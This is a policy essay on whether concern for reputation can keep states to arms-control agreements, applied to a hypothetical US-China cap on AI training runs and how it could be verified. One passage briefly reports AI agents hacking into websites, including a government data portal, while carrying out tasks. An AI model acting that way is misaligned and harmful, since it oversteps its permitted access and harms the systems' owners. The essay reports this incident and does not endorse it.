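Two explanations other than reputation weaken the debt evidence. A government that has just defaulted is often in economic trouble, so lenders may charge it more because they doubt it can pay, whatever they think of its honesty. Governments may also have repaid because they feared force. Tomz argues that states rarely used warships or trade sanctions to collect debts for creditors, but the economists Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier concluded in 2010 that gunboats and foreign control of a defaulter's finances were common and effective between 1870 and 1913.

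Debt differs from arms control in two other ways. A lender knows of a default as soon as a payment is missed, while a hidden missile may go unnoticed for years. A lender can also lend to another country instead, but a state that wants to limit a rival's weapons has to make the agreement with that rival.

Investment treaties come closer to the problem of secrecy. They let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, sometimes in private, so even the accusation may not become public. In *The Reputational Impact of Investor-State Disputes*, Minhas and Remmer (2018) examined all known cases and found that the effects on foreign investment and on countries' reputational rankings varied with how transparent the proceedings were. This supports the premise that others must learn of a violation before it can damage a reputation.

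### Rules on selling weapons

Jennifer Erickson's *Dangerous Trade* (2015) examines why major exporters agreed to stop selling conventional weapons to governments likely to use them against civilians. Exporters lose money and influence under such rules, and most governments had resisted them for decades. The main ones, the European Union's 1998 code of conduct and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, have no inspectors.

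Erickson attributes the decision to join mostly to concern for reputation, specifically a reputation for being what Brewster calls a good global citizen. Governments wanted to be seen supporting rules that their peers supported. She found that export practice changed much less than policy. Other governments seldom penalised a questionable sale, partly because they were selling weapons themselves, so governments gained approval by signing, regardless of what they did afterwards.

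Exporters were more careful when they feared a scandal at home. In 2002 the Belgian government approved the sale of machine guns to Nepal, which was fighting a civil war. A minister resigned over it, and Belgium wrote the European code into national law the following year. In 2019, after the book appeared, campaigners persuaded an English court that the British government had unlawfully licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and Britain granted no new licences for such sales for a year. In both cases citizens, rather than treaty partners, applied the pressure.

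The gap between joining a treaty and complying with it is worrying for arms control. If governments gain most of the credit when they sign, concern for reputation can lead them to join with little intention of changing what they do. When a weapons programme is secret, the threat of scandal at home is a poor substitute for partners' distrust, and it is weakest where the government controls the press.

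### When other members cheat

Few statistical studies look at violations of an arms-control treaty itself. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, studied members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. For each year, he calculated whether the number of members seeking nuclear weapons had risen or fallen over the previous three years. He tested whether a rise made a member more likely to have a weapons programme of its own.

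A worsening record of compliance with the treaty went with a higher chance that members would seek nuclear weapons, but mainly among states that already had strong reasons to want them. For those states, the chance was about 25 percentage points higher when the record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving. For most members, it barely changed. The record also mattered only when at least a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. Kaplow's explanation is that a lack of reported violations doesn't reassure members if inspectors could not have found any.

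Kaplow measures something closer to reciprocity than to reputation. His results concern what other members do about their own weapons, and do not settle whether the violator gets worse terms in later agreements. They do suggest that a state that wants its neighbours to remain without nuclear weapons has another reason to comply, because cheating puts that at risk even if no one ever punishes it.

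The result is hard to interpret because Kaplow dates weapons programmes with hindsight, and governments at the time may not have known about them. It held when he assumed that some states, such as poorer ones or those without a nuclear-armed ally, were unaware of a programme for its first five years. It also held when he counted only violations outside a state's own region, which makes fear of a neighbour's bomb a less likely explanation.

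A common cause remains possible. Taiwan and South Korea both had programmes in the 1970s, when the United States was reducing its military presence in Asia, and each could have started its programme without knowing about the other's. Only nine members had an active programme at any time in the period, so the estimates depend on a few governments.

Those governments also had little basis for predicting how others would treat them. Kaplow notes in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that states which violate security treaties routinely face pressure, including sanctions and military attack, but that each punishing state decides for itself whom to target. A government that is useful to the major powers can reasonably hope they will overlook a violation.

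### How policymakers view their own country's default

The argument's last premise is that leaders care about losing future agreements. Hafner-Burton and colleagues tested part of this on 95 experienced Americans, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. Each read about a proposed trade agreement. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish violations, and the others read that the agreement had no formal penalties. They all estimated how likely they would be to sign it, then estimated again after being told that there was a 50% chance that their own country would fail to comply.

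Before the warning, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60%; afterwards, only 36 did. The average stated chance fell by about 15 percentage points. Formal penalties added only 3 points to the fall, which could easily be chance.

The participants also made 20 choices between $100 within a month and a larger sum a month later, which measured their patience. After the warning, the most patient were about 11 points less willing to sign than the least patient, allowing for their attitudes to risk and their first answers. This fits the reputational argument, in which the discount factor matters because a bad reputation does harm slowly. But Hafner-Burton and colleagues could not assign patience at random, and patient people may differ in other ways that affect their willingness to sign.

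The experiment cannot show that reputation caused the reluctance. Everyone who got the warning also read that failing to comply could reduce the country's credibility, and there was no group without that reminder. Some participants may have feared that other countries would stop complying in return, or thought it wrong to make a promise they might break. A trade deal with an even chance of failing is also worth less, regardless of any effect on reputation.

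The 95 people in the experiment decided whether to sign an agreement. None of them had to decide whether to cheat after signing, as an official would who had signed a missile treaty and was now considering a secret programme. If real officials avoid agreements that their country may break, the ones they do sign will be easier to keep, and compliance will look high for the reason that Downs and colleagues gave.

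### How far the results carry over

The clearest evidence that outsiders punish a violator comes from loans and alliances, where violations are hard to hide. The nuclear evidence covers secret programmes but does not measure what the violator loses.

| Commitment | Who observes a violation | Who reacts | Size of effect | Relevance to secret military programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF currency rules | Banks, traders and IMF staff, quickly | Investors and traders | Signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments; little effect in von Stein's model | Low: restrictions are public, and the Fund screened members first |
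| Military alliances | Everyone, once war begins | Potential allies | Fewer later alliances, and more safeguards in some | Moderate: the stakes are similar, but the violation is public |
| Government loans | Lenders, when a payment is missed | Lenders, who can lend elsewhere | About 4 points more interest in the first year and 2.5 in the second; longer after large losses | Low: detection is certain and partners are replaceable |
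| Investment treaties | The parties; the public only if proceedings are open | Foreign investors | Varies with transparency | Moderate: publicity affects the damage, but the stakes are commercial |
| Arms-export rules | Journalists and campaigners | Voters and courts at home | Small change in exports, except where governments fear scandal | Moderate: the subject is military, but secret programmes rarely cause scandals in time |
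| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, often late | Other members that may want the bomb | About 25 points for high-risk states; close to none for most | High on secrecy, but measures reciprocity |
| Trade agreement in an experiment | Nobody: participants learn of a future risk | Policymakers deciding whether to sign | Stated chance of signing falls by about 15 points | Low: the choice is about signing openly, not cheating in secret |

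## Limits on AI training runs: would a violation be seen?

Training an AI model is hard to detect, unlike a missed loan payment, because the same chips in the same building could be used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Concern for reputation can lead states to keep to a limit on training runs only if other states can find out what the chips were used for and which government was responsible.

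### An agreement to declare large runs

Some promises about AI are almost impossible to check from outside, such as the understanding on military AI that the US treasury secretary described after the Shenzhen summit (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Training a leading model leaves more traces because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

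*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on AI training. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. A run that large would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and let monitors follow it. Developers could still train models of any size, because the agreement is meant to give each side warning of what the other is doing.

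National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies (which rent out computing power) and operators of large computer clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

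Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises, but does not argue that they currently do. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent and decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

The rule avoids disputes like the one over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the model's purpose is irrelevant. An accuser has to show only that a run was large and undeclared. But the accused can still answer that the chips did several smaller runs, or no training at all, and a photograph of the building won't disprove either claim.

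### Finding the chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers cannot do without it. Monitors would need to track new chips, find undeclared existing ones, and check how all of them are being used.

New chips are the easiest to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures they cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers and inspectors should do better.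 Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. This would reveal less about the site than an inspection, but chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

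Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. How useful this is depends on the agreement's threshold. The table assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that a run lasts 90 days.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed | Approximate power |
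|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |

On these figures, satellites could help enforce a threshold of 10^26 but would be of little use at 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier. A treaty with that limit would have to rely on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude, more generally, that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain feasible for longer.

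### Six ways to check what the chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, sets out six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check whether declarations are both true and complete.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
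| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used, from records that the chip signs | Basic versions exist; versions that could withstand a hostile state need research |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Needs research; the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computation than the declared work explains | Could be added to existing chips; the analysis needs research |
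| Whistleblower programmes | Anything employees know, including hidden sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews with employees | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use |

Features inside the chip would give the most exact evidence, because every other method has to infer the chip's activity from outside. But governments would have to trust those features to withstand tampering by a state that owned the chips and might have influenced their manufacture. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with little money have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Flaws in finished hardware often can't be fixed, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

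Network taps and sensors avoid some of this, because both governments could examine the devices before installing them. Monitors would also rerun random parts of a declared run to see whether they got the same result, then check whether the declared work accounted for all the computation. These methods leave a margin of error, so they suit an agreement that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Monitors would also need somewhere to do this checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, outlines a workable scheme that would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides had verified and that could analyse secret data without disclosing it.

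*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated a meter that measures a data centre's electricity use from outside the chips. Over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the meter missed 13% of training runs when the operator used the most effective disguise the study found. That is a good result for a cheap instrument, but if the same false-alarm rate applied to every site on every day, a secretariat watching 100 data centres would get about 36 false alarms a year. Daley's agreement permits small runs without a declaration, so the monitors would also have to measure how much training took place.

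Whistleblower programmes need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, so a secret run on that scale might involve hundreds of people who could report it. Those numbers are less reassuring where the state punishes disclosure. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments waited 17 years for a detailed account from one of them. Fewer people may also know about a run as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

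Satellite images and suppliers' records could support all six layers. Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a determined state could evade them, although a whistleblower or foreign spy might discover the attempt.

Layers of verification are more likely to catch a violation when their failures are independent. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If all three rely on the same incomplete list of chips, a single gap in the list could cause them all to miss the cluster, and the chance may be little better than 50%.

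Baker and colleagues add that a monitoring system is about as strong as its weakest part, because that is where a careful violator will cheat. In the earlier example, exposure meant losing 18 in future agreements. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of undeclared runs at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones. The expected loss from cheating is then 16.2 at a known site and 5.4 at a hidden one, and better sensors at the known sites would not raise the lower figure.

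### Three inspections or seven

Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. Daley's example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

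No scientist could have derived either number of inspections, three or seven, from the seismic data alone. If 40 events in a year look suspicious and one is a real test, inspectors who choose at random have a 7.5% chance of finding it with three visits and 17.5% with seven, both poor odds. If other evidence narrows the list to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. The difference between three and seven then matters a lot, but whether 30% is enough to deter a government or 70% enough to satisfy a parliament is still a political question.

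Scientists knew that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal, but not how practical this would be. Drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley describes how opponents of a ban could exploit this uncertainty by making the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insisting that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters could point to the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle whose standard was right.

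Daley expects the same dispute over training runs, and argues that it will combine with the transparency-security trade-off in a loop:

1. The United States asks China for records to show that it has declared every large run. The records could also reveal how quickly China can assemble computing power, where it is short of equipment and which sites do military work.
2. China restricts the records to protect these secrets.
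3. The restrictions leave doubt about whether China is complying. Opponents of the agreement in Washington use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes China more afraid of espionage.

The same would happen with the roles reversed. AI can make the loop worse, because software that is better at spotting an undeclared run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. The inspected state has to worry about what a rival could learn from stored data with software available five years later, so better monitoring software can make an agreement less likely.

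Daley's argument adds to Coe and Vaynman's model the condition that inspections must also satisfy American senators. In the earlier example, a treaty was possible because inspections had to catch at least 59% of violations to deter cheating, and the inspected state would tolerate a detection rate of up to 80%. If senators insisted on 85%, the treaty would fail, even though 59% would have been enough to deter cheating.

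The loop is a plausible prediction that no AI negotiation has yet tested. Governments have overcome similar difficulties before. The scanner at the Soviet missile plant showed inspectors the one thing they needed to know and revealed little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability, so that the inspected state can check exactly what information the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Research on six narrow verification tasks has shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information, but it has not shown that these methods would work against a major power's intelligence service.

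He also suggests that experts from both sides test possible ways of cheating before negotiators take fixed positions, and publish how uncertain the results are. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing comparable work on methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks that AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, and that even these would only slow the loop.

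If the monitoring equipment filters its findings down to a pass or fail for each site, other states cannot examine the evidence themselves, so a violation may do less harm to the violator's reputation. Whether they believe a "fail" will depend on how far they trust the equipment and the secretariat. If a Chinese site fails, a third state that suspects either is biased towards the United States may go on dealing with China as before.

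### Whose run was it?

Unlike missiles, which governments build, most leading AI models are trained by private companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Proving that a company trained an undeclared model therefore does not by itself prove that its government broke a promise.

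A related problem has already arisen with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as writing that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

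International law usually treats a private act as the state's own only if officials directed it or later adopted it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, though it found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The court also held Iran responsible for the continued occupation, because its leaders had endorsed it and kept it going. A treaty can extend a state's responsibility further, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does by making each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requiring it to supervise them.

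Daley's agreement would also require governments to control their companies through national law. A government that passed no such law, or never enforced it, would be breaking its promise even if it knew nothing about a particular training run.

Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government by whether it reports violations. A government should normally discover an illegal training run on its territory before foreign monitors do, so its silence suggests that it was involved. Silence is stronger evidence when the government watches its companies closely. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a government approved an illegal run, and that a government which approved one would report it only 5% of the time.

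| Chance that an innocent government would discover and report the run | Chance that a silent government approved it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70% |
| 10% | 51% |

When a government has weak oversight of AI training within its borders, its failure to report a violation is almost no evidence that it knew of one and hid it. This gives governments a reason to keep oversight weak, because they can then deny knowing about violations more convincingly. The agreement would have to make good oversight a separate obligation and include checks that governments are meeting it.

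The United States could currently plead ignorance of a violation more easily than China could. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, so other states would be less likely to believe that it didn't know. But several ministries and agencies share the supervision, and one might well not know what another had allowed.

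Some Chinese commentators already doubt that Washington controls its companies. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, a social-media account linked to Chinese state media argued that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. If partners lose confidence in a government's control of its companies, they will consider its promises less reliable. If they still believe it is honest, though, they may ask for stronger domestic laws instead of breaking off talks.

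Pakistan's case shows that a denial can work for a while. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led part of its nuclear programme, confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad and said that the government had not authorised it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The United States publicly accepted that the government was not involved, and made Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" four months later, because it wanted Pakistani help against al-Qaeda. But when Pakistan asked for a civilian nuclear agreement like the one Washington was giving India, President Bush refused, citing the two countries' different histories. Pakistan had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed. Its poor nuclear record still seems to have prevented it from getting a nuclear agreement, even without proof that its leaders had approved the sales.

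Rented chips make responsibility harder to assign. A Chinese developer might train a model in Malaysia on an American cloud company's chips, which would involve three governments. American rules announced on 16 November 2026 aim to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in this way. They require licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

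Licences and customer records could help show who used the chips. But in this example, an American company would hold the records, and China could claim that Washington had altered or selected them. If Malaysia had not joined the agreement, it would have broken no promise. Daley accepts that a working system would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. The agreement would also have to specify whether a run belongs to the country where the chips are, the country where the developer is based, or both.

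Other states are most likely to blame a government for a training run that breaks the limits if it paid for the run, supplied the site, ignored a warning or used the finished model. A government can deny knowledge more plausibly if a private company did a fairly small run abroad and the government stopped and reported it as soon as it found out. Larger runs are easier to detect and also harder for a government to disown, because a data centre that uses 320 megawatts needs a major grid connection and official permits.

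### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, said on Fox News in September 2026 that China had already refused to slow the development of advanced AI. He also said that it would be impossible to verify Chinese promises, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. The Associated Press quoted him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

The technical studies are more conditional. Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments are strongly committed and the monitored countries cooperate. They say that inspectors with extensive access could replace much of the missing technology, but that most of the methods they examined need years of research and that showing that known chips are not doing a large training run appears difficult. Baker and colleagues think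 that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors.

On 24 November, a group of Chinese, American and European researchers published a similar assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

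Sacks is largely right that the United States could prove little today without Chinese cooperation. American intelligence might find a very large data centre, but it would struggle to show what the chips inside had computed. He goes too far in claiming that verification is impossible, because he ignores what inspectors and jointly approved instruments could add. His Cold War comparison is also weaker than he suggests, because SALT I limited only what satellites could count, and an AI agreement could likewise start with only the largest runs.

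One weakness of the studies is that they mostly assume governments want an agreement. Scher later helped draft the superintelligence treaty, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst. Sacks argued more broadly that the United States shouldn't "hand the whole ball game to China", and better sensors would not address that concern. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but considered an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

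### Provable violations and lasting suspicions

An undeclared training run at a known, monitored data centre could seriously damage a government's reputation. The location would show whose territory the run took place on, and the government could not easily dismiss readings from instruments that both countries had approved. However, these instruments do not yet exist in a form that both countries trust.

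Other states could also see a government refuse an agreed inspection, disable a sensor or fail to account for a large number of missing chips. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The accuser would then need to prove only that inspectors were due to enter and that officials kept them out. As Iraq showed, a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation. Partners could fairly conclude that it doesn't keep its promises about access, without concluding that it trained a secret model.

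Satellites, electricity records or suppliers might reveal a large hidden data centre. If the agreement required a full list of chips, failing to declare the ones there would be a violation. But whether anyone had trained a model there would remain in dispute until inspectors got in.

A suspected violation is more likely to remain unproven when the training run is not far above the threshold, the chips are in several countries, or the only evidence comes from a spy or a single whistleblower. The accusing government may refuse to publish what it knows, and other states will tend to believe whichever side they already trust. The suspicion can still make the accuser demand stricter terms next time, but it is unlikely to change how uninvolved states treat the accused.

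Even if a violation can be proven, the threat of exposure deters less when the proof comes after the run. Daley points out that if monitors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to stop it. The violator's reputation may suffer, but the violator keeps the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, starting with closer inspection.

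Some advances might alarm rivals even though the developer's government would have kept the agreement. Better algorithms may let a developer stay under the threshold and still produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to give warning of. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

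## Rapid AI development and the value of a good name

A violator keeps the model it trained illegally, so the prospect of exposure will deter a government only if its leaders value the agreements they stand to lose more than the model. This fourth premise of the reputational argument is especially hard to judge for AI, because nobody knows whether a lead would last for months or permanently.

### A short lead and a lasting one

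In the inequality introduced earlier, a government complies if

G ≤ p·s·v·d/(1−d)

where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of exposure, s the share of future agreements lost, v their yearly value and d the discount factor. With the earlier values of 0.2 for s, 10 for v and 0.9 for d, certain exposure means a loss of 18. Suppose also that being ahead in AI is worth 12 a year while it lasts. None of these figures is an estimate.

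When the lead is short, whether a government complies depends on the chance of exposure. If an illegal run buys a six-month lead, G is 6. A government with a 50% chance of exposure expects to lose 9, so it complies. If it can train the model at a hidden site, where the chance is only 30%, it expects to lose 5.4, so it cheats.

| Chance of exposure | Longest lead that reputation can outweigh |
|---|---|
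| 30% | 5 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 90% | 16 months |

If the lead is permanent, the gain from cheating, G, is 12 × 9, or 108. All the state's future agreements are worth only 90, so it would cheat even if exposure were certain and nobody ever signed anything with it again. More patient leaders would not change this, because patience raises the value of a permanent advantage and the value of future agreements in the same proportion. The decision depends on v, or how much the state would still need from its partners once it was ahead. It would probably need less, since a state with overwhelming power can use threats to get some of what it used to get by agreement. Even a Lawfare essay that calls the AI race misguided accepts that the winner might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance".

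Leaders would have to decide whether to cheat without knowing how long the resulting lead would last. Suppose they expect it to last six months but think it might become permanent. If they have a 50% chance of being caught, a 3% chance of a permanent lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If monitors would catch 90% of illegal runs, the chance of a permanent lead needed to justify cheating rises only to about 10%.

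G may also be much smaller than a rival fears, because a model that its makers can't control is a poor weapon. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some kind of slowdown after AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, although neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. A government that shared the companies' worry might keep a limit on training runs regardless of the effect on its reputation. Its compliance would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once engineers had made such models safe to use.

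### Building trust and spending it

A state that expects a larger prize later has a reason to behave well now. Downs and Jones drew on a model from Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which one player must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other player may be a friend who wants the same outcome or an enemy who wants the opposite, and only its conduct can show which. The stakes vary from round to round, and an enemy does best to be honest while they are low, because a lie would gain little and end its credibility. It lies once the stakes are high enough to be worth that loss. In the same way, a double agent might pass on accurate but minor secrets for years before telling one decisive lie.

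The same logic can apply to treaties. Suppose an opportunistic state expects to sign three AI agreements in successive years. They are worth 1, 3 and 20 to it if it keeps them, and each is worth twice as much if it cheats. Once it cheats, no one signs with it again.

| What the state does | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Breaks the first agreement | 2.0 |
| Keeps the first, breaks the second | 6.4 |
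| Keeps two, breaks the third | 36.1 |
| Keeps all three | 19.9 |

The state gains most by keeping every agreement before the largest one and then breaking that one. If it expected a fourth agreement worth 50, it would keep the third as well. An opportunistic state therefore complies as long as it thinks the most valuable agreement is still to come. In AI, each generation of models may look more valuable than the last, which could keep such a state compliant for years. It would stop complying at the training run its leaders thought decisive.

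Its partners can work this out too. If one state in five is an opportunist, and every state complies while little is at stake, the chance that any particular state is an opportunist is still one in five after ten years of compliance.

Partners can learn more from compliance when keeping an agreement has become unattractive. *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) models a game in which the stakes rise and fall at random. A player earns more by staying in the game when the stakes are high, and a weak player is tempted to quit when they are low. A player therefore builds its reputation by staying when the stakes reach a new low. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a government that kept admitting monitors after a breakthrough had made the agreement less useful to it than ever, but few governments would face that test before the decisive training run.

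### A promise that a stronger state will not need to keep

Sobel's players are unsure of each other's motives. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that states may be unable to trust each other's promises even when they understand each other perfectly. He imagined two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't make cooperation possible here, because the victim of a betrayal may not survive to punish it.

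A slower version of the problem arises when one state is growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power must be to cause a war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so each can expect 0.4 a year from fighting. A new technology will soon raise A's chance to 80%. A could then expect 0.64 from a war and would demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 0.36. B does better over the long run by attacking now, when it can still expect 0.4.

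Both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B. But once A was stronger, it could gain 0.09 a year by breaking the settlement. B knows this, so it cannot rely on A's promise to keep the settlement. If A's chance of winning rose only to 70%, B could still expect 0.44 and would have no reason to attack. Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the two states save by avoiding a war.

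A good compliance record does not solve this problem, because B does not doubt A's character. A's fear of losing other agreements could help, if they were worth more than 0.09 a year to it. But the strength that would let A break its promise to B would also reduce its need for others' cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed such a system, and concludes that nobody could then hold it to its earlier treaties. The conclusion follows if the advantage is real, but the probability is the essay's own judgment.

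One way out does not rely on A's later restraint. Fearon noted that a rising state may have an incentive to limit its own new strength, since doing so can prevent an attack on it. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) extends this idea with a model in which shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over whatever makes them powerful, as they do when they create a demilitarised zone or abandon a weapons programme. A limit on training runs is a bargain of this kind. It tries to prevent the shift in power, whereas a promise to use superintelligence kindly would have to be kept after the shift had happened.

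In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell later acknowledged another objection to his model. It requires a very large shift in power, and real states can offset part of a rival's gain by spending more on arms. Nuclear weapons make this objection stronger for AI, because a lead in software would not bring dominance unless it also let the leader disable its rival's missiles or survive their use.

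Still, a cap on training runs has to be in place before either side expects a lasting lead. After that, the leader has no reason to agree to a cap, as Daley noted about monitoring. Reputation can help sustain a cap while neither side expects to dominate, but it could do very little to restrain a state that already expects to.

### How long leads have lasted

So far, no company has kept the best model for long. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

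These figures describe companies and models, but treaties bind states. Epoch AI also found, in data that run to about the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Over that period, the top place passed from one American model to another while the country kept its lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company falls behind, another may take its place, so one company's troubles are weak evidence that China is falling behind. A company's lead also helps its government only if officials can access the model and know how to use it.

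Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary.

| Source | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models behind by 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* | About 6½ months |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | Could reach 9 months |
| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | About 3% in performance, the smallest on record |

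El Financiero says that China leads on some key indicators and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the price. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making the gap between American and Chinese models look small, but a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. In Epoch's data for late 2025, the best American model scored about 154 and the leading Chinese models about 145, a difference of roughly 6%.

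Capabilities also spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three in an earlier study. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the frontier within about a year.

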